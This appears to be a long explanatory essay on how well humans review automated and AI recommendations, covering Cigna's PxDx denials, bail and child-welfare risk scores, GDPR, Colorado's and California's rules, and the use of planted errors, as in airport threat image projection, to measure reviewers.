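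Penn State describes a 2026 experiment by some of the same group in which all participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient suffered irreversible injury after receiving a drug that made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% if the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with the alert.

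These percentages can illustrate how blame discourages overrides. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one would do equal harm. To protect the person affected, a reviewer should override whenever she thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. But suppose she expects a 50% chance of blame if she follows a wrong recommendation, and a 75% chance if she overrides a right one. To minimise her own risk of blame, she should override only if she is more than 60% sure that the AI is wrong. If making her own judgment first reduces the 75% to 53%, the threshold falls to about 51%.

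The calculation combines two experiments, and real juries hear experts and discuss the case before they decide. Still, it suggests that deciding first may make reviewers more willing to act on a doubt, a benefit the accuracy studies could not detect. In the story, the radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading did not help the patient, but it made the radiologist seem more careful. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection and never find out whether it catches any errors.

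The law scholar Sara Gerke suggests in Medical Economics (2025) that as AI becomes more accurate and common, jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice. A doctor who disagreed with the AI would then have even more to explain.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

Making overrides easier is a good idea only if reviewers tend to use them well, and often they do not. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted better than experts, and note that people who use a model often still do worse than the model alone. When a model predicts better than the reviewer, overriding it is, on average, a mistake, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks or can tell which cases it gets wrong.

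Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in jailing rates between Black and white defendants widened after judges began to receive risk scores. The gap widened because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose the scores favour release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and judges override them for 30% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants. Judges would then jail 100 more Black defendants than white ones, even though the scores treated both groups alike.

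This appears only when someone compares overrides between groups of people with the same score. It isn't visible in the overall override rate, which would be 25%, or in any single case, since each judge could give a reason. When De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar comparison in Allegheny County, they found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool had widened racial gaps. There is no general answer to whether people should be free to override a score, because that freedom did harm in one place and apparently not in the other.

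Spanish police have also done harm by overriding a score. In a case that del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes, a woman reported her husband and asked for protection, and the algorithm rated her risk as low. The officers made no further enquiries and lowered the rating to "no appreciable risk". In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for giving her inadequate protection. Officers may now only raise a risk level, which prevents this kind of mistake.

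The drawback of a one-way rule is that an officer with good reason to think a level is too high cannot lower it. Martínez Garay considers the resulting false alarms acceptable for police work, since protecting a woman hardly restricts the man she has accused. They would be much harder to justify if judges automatically used the same levels to impose restrictions on him before trial.

### Information, authority and time

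The Spanish and Allegheny figures are not directly comparable. The 95% covers all risk levels, most of which may have been right, while the 34% covers only the reports with the tool's strongest warning. No one has identified a set of wrong VioGén levels and checked how many of them officers raised. But given how the two agencies differ, one would expect more successful overrides in Allegheny County.

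| | VioGén | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The officer's answers | County databases |
| What staff can compare the score with | Signs that the form does not cover | The call and the full records |
| Departures allowed | Upwards only | Both ways, with approval for closing marked cases |
| Who does the extra work | The police | Social workers who visit the family |
| Experience | About 2,000 specialists among 27,000 officers | Workers trained before the tool existed |

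The most important difference is probably the information available for checking the score. In Allegheny County, the worker and the software used different information about the family, so an error in one assessment could show up as a disagreement with the other. A Spanish officer checks the risk level against the same answers that produced it. If she failed to ask about something, neither her judgment nor the risk level will reflect it, and she may feel that 35 questions have covered everything, much as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree.

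Formal authority explains less, because both agencies' rules make the cautious choice easier. A Spanish officer may raise any level, and an Allegheny worker may investigate a family with a low score without asking anyone. But caution affects their workloads differently. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as it has the capacity for, so workers could change which families received a visit without adding to the total. In Spain, every raised level gives the police more work.

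Staff need time to use the other two. Allegheny workers had time to open the records, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, but a Spanish officer has to produce a first rating while a frightened woman waits in the station. The 72 hours allowed for the final version could help if the force gives someone time to make the calls.

The council could give Ruth what the Allegheny workers had without buying new software. It could add "relevant evidence missing" to the grounds on her form and have a colleague decide such requests again. If approving a refusal also required her to enter the date of the newest document she had read, agreeing would no longer be much quicker than objecting.

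## Insurance denials signed in seconds, and laws that require real review

A reviewer can approve thousands of refusals when each takes one click. In March 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

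The system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), needs no AI. A bill for a medical test carries one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it accepts each test. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list for that test, the software pays the bill. If it isn't, the software puts the claim in a batch of proposed denials, which a company doctor then signs, according to Consumer Action's (2023) summary of the reporting.

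One of these claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a $350 blood test for persistent bone pain. The physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes the finding that the medical director who signed this denial signed about 60,000 denials in one month.

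The doctor signs such a denial without considering the patient's file, which might explain why this patient needed the test or show that a clerk had entered the wrong code. The home-care refusal was incomplete in the same way, although the council officer did read three documents. The denial still looks sound because it has a licensed doctor's signature and a recognised medical ground, and the diagnosis code on the bill really is missing from the list.

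Many states require medical directors to review patient files, according to Becker's. Reporters Rucker, Miller and Armstrong quote a former Cigna official who helped conceive the system and thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It has also said that the software uses no AI and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Part of this answer is fair, because paying matching claims automatically harms no patient and refusing a bill is less dangerous than refusing an operation. But the complaint is about the claims that did not match, and Cigna has not explained what a doctor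 could examine in about a second when reviewing one.

An insurer also has less reason than a council to want such errors found. The tests on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars, and according to Consumer Action, former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. If 1,000 patients are each wrongly denied $350 and 5% of them appeal successfully, the insurer keeps $332,500. Careful review would take doctors' time and lose the insurer that money. The council officer gained little from checking, but an insurer loses money when a check finds a wrongful denial, unless a court or regulator makes the error expensive.

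### What review time can prove

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Doctors may have reviewed a few denials carefully, but at most one in 250 could have received five minutes, even if the rest had taken no time at all.

No doctor can read a patient's file in a second, so a very short review time rules out a real review of the file. A longer time is only weak evidence of a real review. Participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment spent almost a minute on each table and still accepted many wrong figures.

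If a regulator set a minimum review time, reviewers could open a file and do other work until the time had passed. The rule would also delay decisions that need only seconds, such as rejecting a bill that a hospital has sent twice. A record of which documents the reviewer opened before signing is harder to fake by waiting. It would have settled the dispute between Cigna and the reporters, but it would not show whether the reviewer understood the documents.

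### Two lawsuits and a misplaced figure

Two Cigna plan members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna broke state insurance rules by failing to give each claim a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let part of it continue. It found that the surviving allegations could amount to a breach if true, but did not decide whether they are true.

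The figure that 90% of denials are overturned on appeal comes from a lawsuit that patients' families brought in Minnesota against UnitedHealth over software called nH Predict. Articles often wrongly apply it to PxDx, which is the subject of a different lawsuit.

| | PxDx | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
| What the software does | Matches procedures to accepted diagnoses | Predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital |
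| What a denial costs the patient | The price of a test already done | Further care, or the money to pay for it |
| Main allegation | Doctors sign without opening the file | Staff follow the prediction over the patient's own doctors |
| Figure that people quote | 1.2 seconds per denial | 90% of appealed denials reversed |

Even for nH Predict, the 90% is an allegation, and it covers only the denials that patients appealed. According to the same complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Patients with the clearest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate among unappealed denials could be much lower. It could still be high enough to matter, since many people leaving hospital are too ill to fight an insurer.

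UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. The families allege that managers expected employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, employees had a formal role in the decision but hardly any room to depart from the prediction. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed.

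### A doctor who has to consider the patient

California responded to such cases with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may do so, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Any software the insurer uses in the process must also use the individual patient's history, not only data about groups.

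This directly addresses the flaw in PxDx. A doctor who never opens a file cannot have considered the history in it, so signing medical denials in batches would seem to break the law wherever it applies. But many Americans have health plans in which their employer pays the medical bills itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

Compliance is harder to prove, because the law does not require a doctor to record what she considered or for how long. A doctor who reads the software's case for denial, opens the file for 20 seconds and finds nothing to contradict it has arguably complied. Even screeners at MIT Solve, who read whole applications along with the AI's reasons for rejecting them, reversed only 40% of its wrong rejections.

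### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand that a human intervene and can contest the outcome.

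Organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance adopted in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar line in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

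The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a low score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

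The judgment makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person who passes it on. But a court still has to work out how strongly that person drew on the score. Frequent agreement is unreliable evidence of heavy reliance, since a competent loan officer will mostly agree with an accurate score. The farm trial measured influence by assigning its agent's positions at random, but no bank will do that with its scores.

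California has adopted a more detailed test in its privacy rules, which are separate from its law on insurance denials and cover automated decisions from January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules do not apply to a company if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Ruth, who disagreed with the home-care refusal but had no box to tick, would fail this test because she lacked that authority. Meera would also fail because she missed the hospital letter, but an inspector would have to search the file to discover this. Tom would pass because he read everything, even though he was still persuaded.

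### Colorado puts the burden of proof on the company

In most disputes about human review, only the organisation has the records. Colorado's new rules therefore presume that a score influenced any decision-maker who saw it, unless the company proves otherwise. The state's attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026, under a law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and insurance.

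The law applies only if an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under Rule 6.2, as Staney (2026) quotes it in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a score, ranking or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. To rebut the presumption, the company can offer evidence that the person who decided

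- carried out an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct that review and the expertise it required, or
- made a decision inconsistent with the output.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager interviews the candidates, reviews samples of their work and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the candidate at the top of the list.

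Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were still in draft. The US Chamber of Commerce argued, in Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), that a decision can agree with an output without the output having caused it. That is true, but nobody can show whether it did in an individual case, so either the company or the applicant has to bear the risk of a wrong answer. It is reasonable to put that risk on the company, which decides when its staff see the score and what they write down. The presumption settles only whether the company owes the applicant the law's disclosures and other rights, not whether the company was at fault.

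The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two versions of the test in August. The first would have treated an output as minor only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and its examples of rebuttal evidence included a judgment the decision-maker had recorded before the output was available. The second depended mainly on whether the person had examined other substantial information and had the knowledge and authority to decide on that basis. The adopted wording that Staney quotes is closer to the second version, but also mentions time.

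A judgment recorded before the reviewer sees the AI's output is better evidence of independence than proof of a thorough review. If a manager writes "reject", then sees a low score and rejects the candidate, the score cannot have changed her mind about the outcome. The farm analysts had the time, expertise and authority that Colorado asks for, yet the agent largely determined their analytical decisions. Whether they would have rebutted the presumption depends on the word "independent", the one condition that a timesheet or job description cannot prove. An employer could presumably still offer an early written judgment as evidence of independence.

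Treating an override as evidence of independent review also has a weakness. To look independent, a company could have its staff reject a few recommendations at random, and reviewer C in the opening table might as well have chosen at random.

### What the applicant can do

A company that fails to rebut the presumption has obligations to the people it turned down, and Staney lists the deadlines. The company must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the company has ten days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the rules specify when a company may decline such a request. The law firm Ogletree noted that the August draft emphasised the reviewer's independence and authority to override the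 outcome.

Keeping AI out of the second review protects the reviewer from fluent reasons for the first decision, but it could also deprive her of help. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE left out important content less often than those who worked alone. For an applicant whose problem is a missing document, a second AI that searched the file for what the first had overlooked might be more useful than a tired human with no AI.

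The disclosure may help more than the review does when a recommendation is incomplete, because the applicant often knows what is missing. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft published in August, would require companies to give specific reasons, such as a credit score and length of employment, rather than cite "internal standards or policies." Applicants could also ask for the types and sources of personal data that the system used. If the woman who needed home care had received a list naming her therapist, her family doctor and her own form, she would have seen at once that the hospital was missing, although a reviewer could have checked all three documents without noticing.

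The Colorado law has a gap here. The Colorado General Assembly's statute excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing, so that offices don't have to treat every document search as a decision about somebody. But if a summary leaves out the hospital letter, the officer who relies on it will refuse home care just as if the software had recommended refusal. The August proposals did cover outputs used to screen the data that a decision-maker sees, so much may depend on whether a regulator regards leaving a document out of a summary as summarising or as screening.

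These rules may go untested for some time. They take effect on January 1, 2027, but Staney reports that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general's office also says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw complains that this promise does not bind the office and leaves the phrase undefined. Applicants have as much reason to complain, because when an employer's managers glance at a score and follow it, the violation is usually not egregious or intentional.

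### A duty to be aware of a bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

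These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits and services such as home care, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Probably none of them would apply to PxDx, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in health insurance covers assessing risk and setting prices but does not mention claims. Software that only carries out rules written by people also does not count as AI under the Act.

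In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier found the awareness duty hard to enforce. The Act places the duty mainly on the provider, but much of the bias comes from circumstances the provider does not control, such as caseloads and deadlines. A provider could also meet a duty to enable awareness with a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen, even if neither reduced anyone's reliance on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and suggest that the technical standards that detail the Act's requirements should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

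That research offers little evidence that awareness prevents these errors. The cockpit students still made many of them after hearing them explained, and the Pakistani doctors still made many after taking a course on evaluating AI answers. The Act's wording also covers only part of the problem, because it refers to relying on the system's output, whereas Meera relied on something being absent from the output.

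In any case, an inspector would struggle to prove a violation. Officers' approval rates would not show how many wrong recommendations they had accepted, and asking them whether they were aware of automation bias would not help, because nearly all of them would say yes.

### Can reviewers do what the law asks of them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the problem with requiring human review goes beyond weak enforcement. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies also do harm by making faulty or contested algorithms seem acceptable, since an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

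The person who makes the final decision may also take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

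Cigna's doctors fit this description only in part. Other people wrote the list of accepted diagnoses and lawyers approved the process, but the doctors signed the denials. Unlike pilots in a falling aircraft, however, a doctor at a desk can open a file, and one who signs 60,000 denials in a month must know that she has not read the files. She deserves some blame, but nothing would have changed if the insurer had replaced her with someone who signed the same batches. In this case the plaintiffs sued the company.

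Green proposes instead that, before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency justify using one and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could refuse approval. His proposal still allows people to take part in decisions, but it doesn't count their presence as a safeguard until someone has shown that it is one. An agency that wanted to copy PxDx would have to show that doctors who sign 50 denials in ten seconds catch the wrong ones, which it could not do.

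His proposal covers governments. A private insurer has no voters to approve its software, but a state insurance regulator could ask it for the same evidence. Advance approval can also go out of date, because a model may change or, like the AI in the heart-sound experiment, get steadily worse.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more hopeful about reviewers. In its 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, it agrees that putting a person in the process guarantees nothing and can create false confidence. But it treats effective oversight as something organisations can build by giving reviewers the information they need to question an output, real power to intervene, and suitable training and working conditions.

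Field evidence supports this more than it supports a general claim that people cannot do the job. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they could open records that the software had misread, and experienced readers of brain scans resisted false alarms that misled novices. But Green is right that when a law merely requires a reviewer, the organisation will choose whichever kind is convenient. The conditions the Supervisor lists cost money, and an insurer that profits from unread files will not pay for them voluntarily.

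Both positions therefore lead to a demand for proof. None of the laws described here requires an organisation to find out how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. Colorado comes closest, but its evidence concerns the reviewer's time, authority and sources, and a reviewer with all of these can still miss the letter. An insurer that wanted to prove its doctors' reviews were real could add some denials it knew to be wrong to each batch and count how many the doctors left unsigned.

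## Testing reviewers with planted errors: airport X-ray screening

An insurer that planted wrong denials among the real ones could measure how many its doctors catch, which approval rates cannot show. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them flawed, and two reviewers, Nadia and Paul, each assess all of them. Nadia rejects 40 of the flawed recommendations and ten sound ones. Paul rejects 50 at random, so he catches only two or three flawed ones. Both approve 95%, so a manager could not tell them apart by that figure, just as an auditor could not tell reviewer B from reviewer C in the opening table.

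A reviewer's approval rate depends both on how well she can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones and on how willing she is to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, measures the two separately. It assumes that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from case to case, following one bell curve for sound recommendations and another for flawed ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of these curves, in standard deviations. It is zero if flawed recommendations seem no more suspicious to her than sound ones. The position of her threshold (c) is measured from the midpoint between the averages, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to reject.

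If *H* is the share of flawed recommendations she rejects, *F* is the share of sound ones she rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

| | Nadia | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations rejected (of 50) | 40, so H = 80% | about 2.5, so H = 5% |
| Sound recommendations rejected (of 950) | 10, so F = 1.05% | about 47.5, so F = 5% |
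| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 2.31 = 3.15 | −1.64 + 1.64 = 0 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.73 | 1.64 |

If their manager asks for more scepticism and each now rejects 100 recommendations, Paul will catch about five flawed ones. Nadia will catch about 47, but she will also reject 53 sound ones. Their approval rates are still identical, and neither has become better at telling good recommendations from bad. A warning or a training course can also increase rejections without improving that ability.

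Calculating these figures, like calculating an over-reliance rate, requires knowing which recommendations were flawed. Airports have the same problem when they measure how well screeners inspect bags, and many solve it by planting false weapons.

### Rare targets

Almost every bag is harmless, which makes the few dangerous ones harder to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets people missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

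When people expect to find nothing, they seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. In the terms above, their threshold rises, although some experiments have also found lower sensitivity. Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

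*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering. The failure of enforced waiting is a further reason to doubt that a minimum review time would much improve the review of insurance claims.

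Someone who reviews a good AI's work is also looking for rare errors. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about automation complacency among their staff. But reading a file is not much like scanning a picture for a shape, so the fourfold rise can't be used to estimate how many more flaws office reviewers would miss.

### False weapons in real bags

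Threat image projection adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to those that screeners examine at work. Usually, the machine picks a weapon from a library and merges it with the image of a real passenger's bag. Other systems show a ready-made image of a whole bag with a weapon inside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires that the weapon not always appear in the same place and that screeners get no warning. Systems that use whole-bag images need a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice in 12 months.

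When a screener suspects a weapon, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her a message indicating whether it planted one. If it did, she examines the image again without the planted weapon, because the passenger's bag still needs checking. If it did not, staff inspect the bag further. When she overlooks a planted weapon, the system shows her a message and the image she missed. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to keep each person's results for at least 12 months.

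*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system planted an image of a weapon in 2.9% of bags. To check whether screeners' scores on these images were meaningful, the study compared them with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener's odds of finding the item in a covert test were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

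The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overestimate how many real weapons screeners would find, because detection was higher for planted images than in covert tests. The system also recorded only hits and misses on planted images and gave no usable count of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The resulting queue would soon make this obvious, but a screener who was only somewhat more willing to press the button would look more skilled than she was.

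### Whether planting improves detection

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter among similar ones, such as a T among Ls, with each target appearing in 10% of ordinary trials. They mixed in 50 extra trials that contained a target, and usually showed students afterwards where it had been. Detection in the ordinary trials improved in all four experiments. In the last experiment, it rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%.

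However, in one experiment where students looked for both a T and an O, those who saw only one of these letters in the planted trials did not get better at detecting the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggests this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not look at more shapes overall. If office reviewers behave similarly, a council that planted only misquoted documents would make its officers better at finding misquotations but not omissions.

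Planting helped even without feedback, probably because it made targets seem more common. But detection of the letter that the researchers planted less often improved only among students who received feedback. An organisation that plants some kinds of error only rarely should therefore show reviewers what they missed.

There is less evidence from real work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier set of experiments by Wolfe's group, only one of seven remedies raised detection. That remedy was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases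 did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader is expensive, but it means that planted cases are no substitute for one. Planted errors are better supported as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it.

### Planting a missing letter

The simplest error to plant in a home-care recommendation is a false statement. The assistant could quote the therapist as finding that the applicant dresses alone when the assessment states that she needs help. An officer can catch this by opening the document that the assistant cites. To test whether officers notice omissions, the council needs an incomplete recommendation like the original refusal. It could build one as follows:

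1. Take a closed case in which one document changed the decision, and alter the names and details.
2. Remove that document and have the assistant write its recommendation from the rest, so that the style is the usual one.
3. Put the document back where officers would normally find it.
4. Check that every stated reason is true, and that the missing fact appears nowhere in the recommendation or the documents it cites.
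5. Ask two experienced officers, working separately from the full file, whether the document changes the decision.
6. Make a twin of the file in which the hospital letter is only a reminder about an eye test, so that the refusal is sound.

Different officers should see the two versions. The twin makes it possible to measure false alarms, which the airport data did not, because officers who reject the refusal in both versions are reacting to the existence of a hospital letter and not to what it says.

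The fourth step is harder than it looks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, deleted facts from clinical notes to test whether AI checkers would notice. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts to delete a fact completely, 55 failed the researchers' check, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In the home-care file, the family doctor's summary might also mention the fall, so an officer could pass the test without opening the hospital letter.

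Fox and colleagues also report a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. This suggests that omissions aren't always harder to notice. A doctor who knows what a good reply should contain can perhaps notice a gap in a short message, whereas an officer has to search a long file for a letter she has no reason to expect.

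AI checkers have more trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. An organisation should therefore count omissions and false statements separately, whether its reviewers are people or machines, because reviewers could do well on average while missing every error of one kind.

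Planted errors can also show how much checking a task needs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked short financial summaries, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts. It caught all of them when it could look up nine, because that was enough to check everything that mattered. An officer can never be as sure that she has checked everything, because the decisive letter may not have reached the file.

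As well as recording whether the officer approved the refusal, the council's software should log which documents she opened and let her note a doubt. These records would distinguish the three officers who wrongly approved the original refusal. Meera would never have opened the letter. Tom would have opened it and noted nothing. Ruth would have opened it and noted that the refusal was wrong, which would be a reason to change the form rather than retrain her.

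### How many are enough

Suppose that ten officers each review ten planted omissions and together catch 60 of the 100. The usual 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.6 ± 0.096,

or about 50% to 70%. With only 20 planted omissions and the same rate, the interval would run from 39% to 81%, too wide to show whether the office catches most omissions or fewer than half. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 370. The formula also treats the results as independent. If all ten officers saw the same ten files, one unusually easy file would raise everyone's score, so it is better to use many different files.

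Judging individuals takes far more tests. Researchers describe a score's reliability as the share of the differences between people that reflects real differences and not chance. At the airport, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. Their data closely followed a standard formula for what happens when a test becomes *k* times as long:

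new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Doubling the number of images in a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes almost four times as many images. The number of images needed for a given reliability also grew as screeners' scores rose, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish between screeners. By the last half-year of the study, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images.

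The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months. A council officer who handles 50 requests a week, one of them planted, would need about two years to see 100 planted requests. By combining its officers' results, the council can find out within months whether its review works as a whole, but each officer would see too few planted requests for the council to fairly discipline her over her score.

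The office can also use its score to estimate how many real flaws got through. If officers catch 60% of planted omissions and find 12 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 20 real ones (12 / 0.6), and eight reached applicants. If real omissions are harder to spot than planted ones, and officers catch only 40% of them, there were 30 and they missed 18. The airport results suggest that the first estimate is likely to be too low.

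### Tests that reviewers recognise

Screeners can sometimes tell a planted weapon from a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images where the system had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had used a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such faults could score well on planted images and still miss real weapons.

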